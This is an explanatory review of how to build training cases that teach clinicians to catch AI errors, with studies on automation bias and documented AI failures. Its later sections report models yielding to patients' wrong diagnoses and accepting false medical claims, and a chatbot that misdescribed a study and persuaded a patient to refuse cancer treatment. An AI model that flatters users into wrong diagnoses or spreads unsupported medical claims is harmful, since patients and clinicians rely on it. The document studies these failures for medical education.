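# Adversarial case design for training clinicians to detect AI errors

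## What is an adversarial training case, and what is it meant to correct?

An adversarial training case is a clinical case paired with a flawed AI output, such as a scan reading or a summary of the patient's record. The error is of a kind that real AI systems have made. Clinicians work through these cases to practise catching the error, or to find out whether they can. The method is part of medical education but draws on older research, mostly from aviation and process control, into how people supervise automated equipment.

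Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch the mistakes of the AI tools they use, but in experiments clinicians have missed many of them. Those results don't show whether practice on faulty output or general teaching about AI would help clinicians catch more mistakes, and evidence about one kind of training doesn't settle whether the other works.

In an invented example, a 71-year-old man is due for bowel surgery in the morning, and an AI tool has condensed forty pages of his record into half a page for the surgical team. The summary mentions his atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke) and lists his blood-pressure tablets and his statin. It leaves out apixaban, the anticoagulant he takes twice a day to prevent clots, which is listed in a letter from his family doctor deep in the record. The clinician has both the summary and the record, and must say whether the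 operation can go ahead as planned. A surgeon who trusted the summary would be operating on a patient with a higher risk of bleeding.

An adversarial training case uses a fictional patient to illustrate a real failure mode (a recurring way in which an AI system goes wrong). In *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, a test of an AI history-taking tool on 100 scenarios, 31 of the 58 errors were omissions, including of clinically important medicines. The assessors rated none of the 58 errors as highly severe, so although omissions were common in that tool, the result doesn't show that they often caused serious harm.

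A set made up only of such cases would teach clinicians to reject every summary, since doing so would earn full marks. The set therefore also needs control cases, in which the AI output is correct. A useful control for the man above would be a second patient with atrial fibrillation whose summary also lists no anticoagulant, but correctly, because the cardiologist stopped the drug after a stomach bleed. For every case, an expert panel agrees on the correct answer, called the reference answer. A case library is a maintained collection of adversarial and control cases with their reference answers and teaching notes.

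An adversarial training case is one that the writer picks because it is likely to expose a weakness. This differs from the usual meaning of "adversarial" in computer security, where it refers to an attack in which someone tampers with an input to fool a system. *Distilling AI Workforce-Readiness Competencies for U.S. Pharmacists from Job Advertisements* also uses the word for a search for weaknesses. Some employers wanted pharmacists to write cases that would reveal whether a model took account of pregnancy, organ failure or other drugs, and the study classes this work as "adversarial medication-safety testing". A training case tests the clinician rather than the model.

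### The outputs a clinician has to judge

AI output reaches clinicians in roughly four forms. Image-reading software marks a spot on a mammogram or chest film, or classifies the whole image. A risk score estimates what may happen to a patient, as a number or a band. A drafted note is a summary, a letter or an account of a consultation that the clinician is supposed to read before relying on it. A chatbot answers a question typed in ordinary language, and its answer may contain a hallucination, which is plausible-sounding content that is false or unsupported. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* lists medical forms of hallucination, including fabricated citations and answers that do not fit the patient.

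Some AI outputs take much more effort to check than others. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that a reader can easily check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it, while checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis alone. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis for why AI help has raised detection rates in screening but not physicians' scores on open-ended cases. The only real way to check a drafted note is to go back to the record, which is the work the note was meant to save.

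Risk scores are even harder to use in training cases. *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) includes a constructed teaching example in which a resident wants to treat a man with pneumonia at home, and an AI tool gives a 23% probability that home treatment will fail. One patient's outcome cannot show that 23% was wrong. A training case built on a risk score therefore needs an error that a clinician can find in that patient's data, such as a wrong age or an old blood result among the inputs.

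### Automation bias and under-reliance

These cases are mainly meant to correct automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition from human-factors research, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

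*Black Box Warning* cites an example of the first from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a false automated reading of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and some patients received anticoagulants they did not need. The man awaiting surgery is an example of the second, because the problem was a missing line, not bad advice to his surgeon.

Lyell and colleagues tested for both errors in one experiment, with a design close to that of a modern case set. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every patient's list contained one drug that was plainly dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software raised an alert for the dangerous drug. In others it missed that drug and raised a false alert for a safe one, and in the rest it gave no alerts. The correct alerts served as control cases, and the scenarios without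 alerts showed how students did unaided. Students made both kinds of error more often with wrong alerts than with no alerts, even though they had been told that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check against a drug reference one click away.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, give the two errors separate names. They reserve "automation bias" for active recommendations and propose "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of taking a system's silence as reassurance. They argue that the usual remedy, making clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the AI result, cannot work when the AI flags nothing. In their example, a radiology department uses software that finds 95% of lung nodules. Radiologists write down an independent reading for the films it flags, but nothing prompts them to do so when it misses a nodule. However, Karraz and Shahin assume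 that the safeguard applies only to flagged films. A department could cover unflagged films too by requiring an independent reading of every film first, though this would take more time. The construct is also untested so far. A broader definition of automation bias that covers both errors is more useful for designing cases, because it requires the writer to include missing findings as well as false ones.

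Cases in which the AI misses a finding may deserve extra weight, because automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, which reports this, also says that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. But the evidence on workload is mixed. Lyell and colleagues interrupted some of their students and gave some scenarios more complicated histories, and neither made a measurable difference.

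The opposite fault is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct AI output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond AI advice* that people often ignore accurate advice and rely too heavily on inaccurate advice. The students in Lyell's study overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of scenarios. Under-reliance may also explain the results of a trial that Sánchez reviews. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. The trial's investigators proposed several explanations, including that physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but they tested none of them.

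A course that taught only suspicion could replace the fault of accepting wrong outputs with that of rejecting right ones. Scoring methods therefore measure how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity, or d′) separately from how readily that person rejects outputs in general (the response criterion).

### When clinician and AI are each right or wrong

A finer classification comes from an exchange about a skin cancer study. Dermatologists in the study classified the same images of moles as melanoma or harmless three times, at least two weeks apart: alone, with an AI system's diagnosis, and with an AI system that also explained its diagnosis. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler commented that the study's analysis should distinguish three types of error. In *Reply to*, a response to that comment, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) accepted the three types, added a fourth, and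 listed the four ways a joint decision can be correct.

"True" and "false" refer to whether the AI's answer is correct, and "confirmation" and "conflict" refer to whether it matches the clinician's first answer. The counts below, from the same paper, cover 109 physicians and compare their unaided diagnoses with those they made using the AI that gave explanations.

| First answer and AI output | Name | The error | The correct course | Type of training case |
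|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right, AI wrong | False conflict | Switches to the wrong answer (64) | Keeps the right answer (82) | Adversarial |
| Both wrong | False confirmation | Keeps the wrong answer (131) | Changes it anyway (19) | Adversarial |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | True conflict | Keeps the wrong answer (160) | Switches to the right answer (199) | Control |
| Both right | True confirmation | Switches to a wrong answer (58) | Keeps the right answer (795) | Control |

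Adversarial cases can target the two "false" errors, and control cases can target the two "true" ones. The case writer controls only whether the AI is right. Which error a learner might make also depends on what the learner thought before seeing the AI output, so an exercise must collect an answer first to distinguish false conflict from false confirmation. With an AI-drafted note, there is often no first answer to collect, so both errors can be recorded only as accepting a wrong output.

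Adversarial cases are best suited to false conflict, where the clinician has the right answer and must keep it when the AI confidently gives a wrong one. In the melanoma data, physicians did so in 82 of 146 cases. In false confirmation, where the clinician and the AI are both wrong, physicians reached the right answer in only 19 of 150 cases. The AI's agreement gives them no reason to look again, and a clinician who cannot recognise a melanoma needs to learn about melanomas, which practice at doubting software does not teach. An adversarial case can still help if the record contains evidence against both answers, such as the family doctor's letter in the surgical example.

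Some proposed safeguards also fail when the physician and the AI agree. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues describe Kempt and Nagel's proposal to let AI serve as the second opinion unless it diverges significantly from the first physician's view. That rule misses any error the physician and the AI share.

Some of the 58 switches away from a shared correct diagnosis may be ordinary inconsistency, because physicians saw the same images in three rounds, weeks apart, and people do not always repeat their own answers. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations from the AI might be the cause. They also report that the 15 physicians who were more accurate than the AI made 38 wrong diagnoses with its help, against 26 without. Part of that rise would probably have occurred without the AI, because people selected for an unusually good first round tend to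 do less well in the second. The scheme suits a task with two possible answers. With more than two, the clinician and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree, and the table has no row for that case.

Disagreement between a learner and the AI does not by itself show that either has made a mistake. Heslin stresses this about the constructed examples, where the AI may lack context that the learner has, or its output may reflect a different tolerance for risk. Those examples are good material for discussion, but they become adversarial training cases only once a panel has established that the AI output is wrong.

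### Notice, verify, override, record

The cases are meant to build a skill with four steps: noticing a possible error, verifying it, overriding the AI, and recording the change. In the surgical example, the clinician notices that a patient with atrial fibrillation has no anticoagulant on his medication list, then opens the record or asks the patient to verify. The clinician then corrects the list, changes the plan for the morning, and records what was wrong and why the plan changed.

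Regulators and teachers ask for much the same things in different words. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly and disregard or reverse that output. In the United States, one condition for exempting decision-support software from regulation as a medical device is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Heslin's last debriefing question after a case is how the learner would document and justify a disagreement with the AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* recommends a structured log of the reasons for both accepting and overriding the model's reading.

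Noticing that apixaban is missing from the list does not protect the patient until someone puts it back. A clinician who suspects an error can still fail at any later step. Some check the advice but miss the error. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Others doubt the advice but do not feel entitled to act on their doubts. A consultant surgeon interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a confident wrong answer, and 17 of the 22 participants raised the same worry about confidently wrong AI. These interviews record opinions and do not measure how often doubts go unspoken.

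Overriding the AI without verifying first is no safer. In the control case, it would restart the anticoagulant that the patient's cardiologist stopped after a bleed. Requiring a reason for an override doesn't guarantee a good one either. Lyell's software required students to enter a reason before dismissing an alert, and they still dismissed correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios.

Recording matters most for later patients. An uncorrected summary may mislead the next doctor who reads it, and some failures only show up across many patients. Sánchez gives the example of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. In the independent evaluation, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge its overall performance. Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians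 disagree with or override a system as a possible warning sign, but this idea still needs prospective validation.

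## How often do clinicians miss AI errors?

Researchers have tried to measure how often clinicians miss AI errors by showing them wrong output and recording their responses. The results differ too much to average. In a mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists chose the right grade less than half the time when the AI suggested a wrong one. In a study of skin disease, wrong suggestions barely changed the accuracy of primary care physicians. None of these experiments gave participants practice in detecting errors beforehand, so the results are a baseline for training to improve on.

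Most of the experiments recorded whether the participant's final answer was right, not whether the participant caught the AI's error. A radiologist who rejects the AI's wrong grade but picks a different wrong one has caught the error, but the answer is still scored as wrong. The catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that a clinician rejects) is therefore at least as high as accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong, and it may be much higher.

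### Students judging an AI's answers

Waldock, Lam and colleagues ran the most direct test during a revision lecture at Imperial College London in January 2024 and reported it in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI outputs?* (2025). They had put ten five-option exam questions to GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and it had answered five wrongly. Final-year medical students said whether each answer was correct and what information they needed to decide, and the analysis covers 148 of them. On the median question, 61% judged the model's answer correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. The median fell to 56% once the researchers excluded students whose justifications were vague or inaccurate.

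The results for individual questions suggest that students had more trouble recognising correct answers than wrong ones. Between 59% and 83% of students recognised each wrong answer, but only 47% to 64% recognised each correct one. A test containing only GPT-3.5's mistakes would have hidden this under-reliance. Part of the difference may come from declining attention, because the response rate fell from 98% to 59% during the session. Students did best on the two questions with the most responses, and the model had got both of them wrong.

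The 56% is the median, across ten questions, of the share of students who judged a question correctly and could say why. The paper's discussion misdescribes it as the share of the 148 students who could do the task. Citations that present it as a score after training are also wrong, because the researchers gave the students no training in judging AI output before the questions and gave feedback only after they had answered. When the survey asked which parts of medical school had helped, 72% of the comments on the most valuable official teaching named the pathology module or interactive case sessions. Those comments are opinions about earlier teaching in medicine, and the study had no comparison group that could show whether the teaching made students better at spotting errors.

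Clinicians at work are rarely asked so directly to judge the AI. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested how AI explanations affect students' answers to clinical questions. They randomised 111 medical students to three groups, with 37 in each according to the trade site EndoAI (2026). All three groups answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group worked without AI, another read correct AI explanations, and the third read flawed AI explanations written in an authoritative tone. The flawed explanations significantly lowered accuracy compared with no explanation, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it.

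The finding of harm is the stronger of the two. The groups were so small that the trial could have missed a modest benefit from correct AI explanations. The students had also not yet started clinical training, and had little experience of patients to check a fluent explanation against.

In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial on the trial, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out that students' confidence rose with AI help, and that students who read misleading explanations tended to be confident in their answers whether they were right or wrong. A student who feels unsure may look something up or ask a senior colleague, but misleading explanations can remove that doubt as well as supply the wrong answer.

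### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Practising clinicians are also vulnerable. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied clinicians from 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that they were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine vignettes (short written cases) of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw AI predictions for six of the patients. The researchers randomised 226 clinicians to see predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

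Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from a standard model and from one the researchers had made systematically biased. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over their baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3% when they saw the biased model's predictions. Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, which is discouraging for designers who hope that showing how a model reached its answer will let clinicians spot a bad one. General knowledge of AI does not seem to be enough either. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, physicians scored lower with flawed ChatGPT advice even after a 20-hour AI literacy programme.

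Written reasoning may help clinicians catch AI errors better than marked-up images do. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient vignettes that combined text and scans. They saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, 7.2% ahead of the group that saw only a diagnosis and 9.7% ahead of the group that saw five. Spitzer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. That is plausible, since a reader can check a written step against the case, while a highlighted patch on an X-ray shows only where the model found its evidence. But these figures compare overall accuracy, which would also rise if the reasoning made radiologists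 more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

### Does experience protect?

Four imaging studies compared people at different stages of training, and in all four the least experienced did worst when the AI was wrong. The results differ on whether AI errors affected the most experienced at all.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Eleven of the radiologists were classed as inexperienced and had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

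Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities such as fractures on X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was a real neural network that had performed well in the laboratory but performed badly on hospital X-rays, misjudging 9 of the 21 examinations. Each participant received three randomly chosen examinations. They gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, then saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

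In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Judging from the counts, ten of the scans had a false alarm, meaning the AI had marked a harmless feature of an artery as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in the vessel wall).

In the fourth study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast-imaging reports without images, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each report had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. Half of all the estimates the residents judged were wrong. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their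 fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| Study | Wrong outputs | What the percentages compare | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 | Right grade with a correct suggestion, then with a wrong one | 79.7% to 19.8% | 82.3% to 45.5% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 | Right diagnosis before wrong AI feedback, then after it | 59.0% to 49.4% | 68.6% to 64.3% |
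| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | 10 of 20 | Scans rated unremarkable without a false alarm, then with one | 63.3% to 23.3% | 63.3% to 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half | Right management with a correct estimate, then with a wrong one | 77.3% to 45.3% | 90.7% to 89.3% |

The drop among very experienced radiologists in the mammography study is by far the largest in the right-hand column, partly because the study compared correct AI suggestions with wrong ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have graded the same images alone. The gap between 82.3% and 45.5% therefore includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The radiography and aneurysm studies compare wrong output with no AI at all, which isolates the harm and gives a smaller number.

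That can't be the whole explanation, because Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also compared correct with wrong output and found almost no drop among advanced residents. Their task was easier, though. The written reports already described the findings, so residents only needed to know what those findings meant. The wrong estimates also differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a resident who had just read a description of a typical cancer could see that a low risk made no sense. A radiologist grading a mammogram has to find and interpret the abnormality first, and a suggested grade may change how an ambiguous shadow looks.

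The two breast-imaging studies also gave participants different reasons to trust the AI. Radiologists in the mammography study saw ten correct suggestions in a row before any wrong one. The residents saw wrong estimates half the time, and the advanced ones evidently noticed. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 5 in correct estimates and 1 in wrong ones. Early-stage residents were less confident in wrong estimates (median 3) than in correct ones (median 4), but they often followed the wrong ones. When the AI gave a low risk for a cancer, their rate of correct management fell from 92% to 48%.

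The radiography result is weaker than it looks in the table. Only 53 student decisions and 39 radiographer decisions followed a wrong AI verdict, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that students changed their minds more often, which they reported doing in 32.7% of cases after the AI's verdict, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. The AI's errors may also have been unusually easy to resist, because it tended to fail on examinations that people found easier. Before any AI feedback, participants were right 62.3% of the time on examinations the AI would get wrong and 49.2% of the time on those it would get right.

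In the aneurysm study, the AI's false alarms influenced less experienced readers more. Moderately experienced readers rated 60.0% of the scans unremarkable on their own and 46.7% when the AI gave false alarms, a change between those of the other two groups. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change, but this is weak evidence that experts are immune to false alarms, because the study included only a few such readers and each group made only 30 of these readings.

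### The skin-disease study

The strongest claim that experience protects against AI errors comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They ran two experiments, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians, and also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. Everyone judged 12 photographs of skin, with and without AI. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

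Members of the public judged whether moles were melanomas with help from an AI that was wrong on two of their 12 images. Their overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% because the AI was usually right and they tended to follow it. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points among those who saw only a prediction and by 21.1 points among those who read a written explanation.

Xu and colleagues found that those misleading explanations rarely described signs that were absent, but often applied real diagnostic criteria to features that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the AI called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that one half did not match the other. That kind of error is hard for a layperson to catch because the observation is roughly true and only the conclusion is wrong.

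Physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of the 12 photographs on average. Its wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever the form of explanation. Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall". *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, summarizes the result as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

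The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, which could mean that they recognised bad advice or that they would have been wrong anyway. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had very little room to fall. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has been misled but scores the same as before. The physicians were willing to take the AI's suggestions, since the share of cases in which one of their three diagnoses was right rose by 43.5 percentage points with its help.

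The comparison with students avoids the problem of different tasks, but it has a related weakness. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if all their correct answers came on images that the AI had also got right, and found more deferential participants among students than among physicians. But someone who ignored the AI completely would also count as deferential after failing two or three difficult images on their own. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. This definition also partly explains why deferential physicians had done worse unaided, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the weakest performers are the easiest to mislead.

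Even so, Xu and colleagues reasonably suggest that physicians, because of their experience, use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form one. Consistent with this, the share of physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion with a written explanation before giving their own diagnosis than when they answered first. Final accuracy did not differ by order, though, so the evidence for answering first is weaker than the change in deference suggests.

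Together with the imaging studies, this suggests that knowledge of the specific kind of case protects clinicians, and that years in practice are a rough proxy for that knowledge. The advanced residents whose performance held steady had completed a rotation in breast imaging, although the study can't separate the effect of the rotation from that of extra years. In the skin study, participants with more expertise in skin disease deferred less to the AI, even apart from the difference between physicians and students. A senior physician working outside their own field may be little better equipped than a student to challenge a confident AI suggestion. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study knew the field and still erred on more than half of the images that came with an incorrect suggestion.

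### From experiments to practice

These studies show that wrong AI output can mislead clinicians, but not how often it does so in clinical practice, because the researchers set the AI's error rate. That rate ranged from about a fifth in the skin study to half in the breast-imaging reports. People are reportedly less alert to errors in a reliable system, so experiments with frequent errors could understate the share of errors that clinicians miss in practice.

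Other features of the experiments could bias the results in the opposite direction. Physicians in the skin study worked from a photograph, without a history or physical examination. In the radiography study, 42.6% of participants viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone, which clinicians would not normally use to report a fracture. Ong and colleagues note that Teng's students worked unsupervised in a test-taking setting, whereas a student on a ward has seniors who may catch the mistake. Clinicians may also try harder when a patient could come to harm. Sánchez, whose review covers the mammography experiment, therefore treats simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs confirmation, and says they do not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

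A high rate of missed errors also doesn't mean that clinicians would do better without the AI. Sánchez reviews a trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme that randomised almost 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76. The trial measured the combined result and did not count how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, so they may still have followed some wrong readings. A hospital needs evidence on both overall results and error detection, because a tool can improve results overall while clinicians fail to challenge its remaining errors.

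No participants in these experiments had to check a drafted note against a patient's record. They saw an image or a short case containing the relevant facts, with the AI output beside it. A surgeon who reads a half-page note instead of the forty-page record would have to search the record to discover that the note omits apixaban. We can't estimate how often surgeons would catch that omission from results on mammograms and exam questions.

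## Which AI failures are documented well enough to teach from?

The summary that left out apixaban is fictional, but real AI summaries also leave things out. A training case is fair only if there is evidence that AI systems make that kind of mistake. Researchers have measured invented facts, omissions and agreement with a mistaken user in fairly recent models. There is much less evidence for right answers with wrong reasoning, and for worse performance in particular groups of patients.

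### Inventions and omissions

An invented fact can look harmless. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. One AI-written summary gave worsening diabetes control as the reason for a higher dose of metformin. In the full record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not been done yet.

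Misdescribing a real study can do more damage. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia whose chatbot convinced him in 2025 that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. The chatbot cited a study but described it inaccurately, and two doctors who had written the study contradicted the chatbot. He still refused treatment until it was too late, and died of the cancer. A misdescribed study is harder to catch than a made-up reference, because anyone who searches for the paper will find it.

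Newer models still fabricate information. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions. GPT-5.6 averaged 2.95 fabricated entries per run, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.06 and Claude Opus 5 3.69. Many were wrong generic drug names, which the models had to infer because the prescriptions never gave them. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found no confirmed clinical hallucinations in 135 letters to insurers by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only five letters had a detailed manual review, so the others may contain undetected errors. The prompts for these letters supplied the clinical facts in a structured form. The difference between the two results suggests that models are more likely to fabricate information when they have to fill a gap.

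The reported rates also depend on what counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites rates of 15% to 35% for AI-written clinical notes, but argues that such studies often make no allowance for reasonable clinical inference. The metformin example is a borderline case, since worsening control is the usual reason to raise a dose. Asgari and colleagues found a much lower rate, as summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 450 AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%, with an omission rate of 3.45%. That is still about one hallucination for every two or three notes.

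The best example of omissions in a working product comes from Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried a summary tool made by Epic, which supplies electronic record systems, and commented on 147 summaries. Their comments included 46 reports of missing information and five of false information. One summary did not mention that a woman was having tests for a kidney transplant. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could take in only a few notes at a time. Newer models accept far more text, but that would not have prevented this omission, because the transplant tests were in a note that the tool had summarised.

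More recent models also leave things out when they give advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on requests for specialist advice. Following the recommendations as given could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by wrong advice. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for wrong advice, and Claude Opus scored 0.79 and 0.16. Opus had the lowest omission score of the six, but it also did the scoring, so that result deserves some caution. Both studies tested models on giving advice, which is a different task from passing on what a record contains.

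### Errors that start with the record or the user

AI systems can also repeat someone else's mistake. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the case of a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis whose methotrexate bottle was labeled for daily use. Patients with arthritis normally take this drug once a week, and a daily dose can kill. Her outside records listed the dose but not the schedule. The model recommended refilling the daily prescription, although its instructions were to name any missing information that would change its advice.

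Omar and colleagues tested this failure on a very large scale in *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The researchers also used 140 examples of misinformation from online forums and a set of invented vignettes. They put more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models, asking about each text first in neutral terms and then with ten kinds of misleading argument. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, gives smaller figures of nine models and more than a million prompts.

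Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with the neutral question, the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of queries about discharge notes and 8.9% of those about forum posts. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false statements overall, while the most susceptible models accepted up to 63.6%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Larger models generally did better. Most of the misleading arguments made the models less likely to accept a false claim. But a senior doctor's endorsement raised acceptance from 32% to 35% across all the material, according to Science-Based Medicine.

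Klang, who co-led the study, said in a statement quoted by Reuters that a claim's wording affects these models more than its correctness does. But the comparison does not isolate wording, because the discharge notes contained newly invented advice, while the forum posts repeated common myths that may have been debunked in the models' training data. Acceptance was also low for the invented vignettes, which physicians had written, so clinical language alone probably doesn't explain the high acceptance rate for discharge notes.

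The 46.1% also doesn't measure how often summaries contain errors, because Omar and colleagues asked the models to look for incorrect information, and a summary tool usually has no such instruction. If a summary repeats the cold-milk advice, checking it against the note won't reveal the error, because the note contains the same advice. The clinician needs medical knowledge to catch it. Some of the published examples are fairly mild, such as avoiding citrus before a laboratory test, so the methotrexate case would make a better lesson. It shows that a newer model can still accept a dangerous statement from its source, but one output can't show how often this happens.

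A model may also adopt its user's mistake, which researchers call sycophancy. Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient kept insisting on a wrong diagnosis without adding any new symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis 32.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of these conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of them, mostly to something the patient had not suggested. Patients who only expressed doubt also changed the models' diagnoses more often than most patients who named a disease. Some of this behaviour is therefore instability under any challenge, and a realistic case could show a model switching from a good diagnosis to one the patient never suggested.

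The leukaemia case is a real example of a chatbot reinforcing a false belief, but it is an unclear teaching example because, according to the same account, the chatbot had convinced the patient of the complication in the first place. A case writer would need the conversation to see who first raised the complication.

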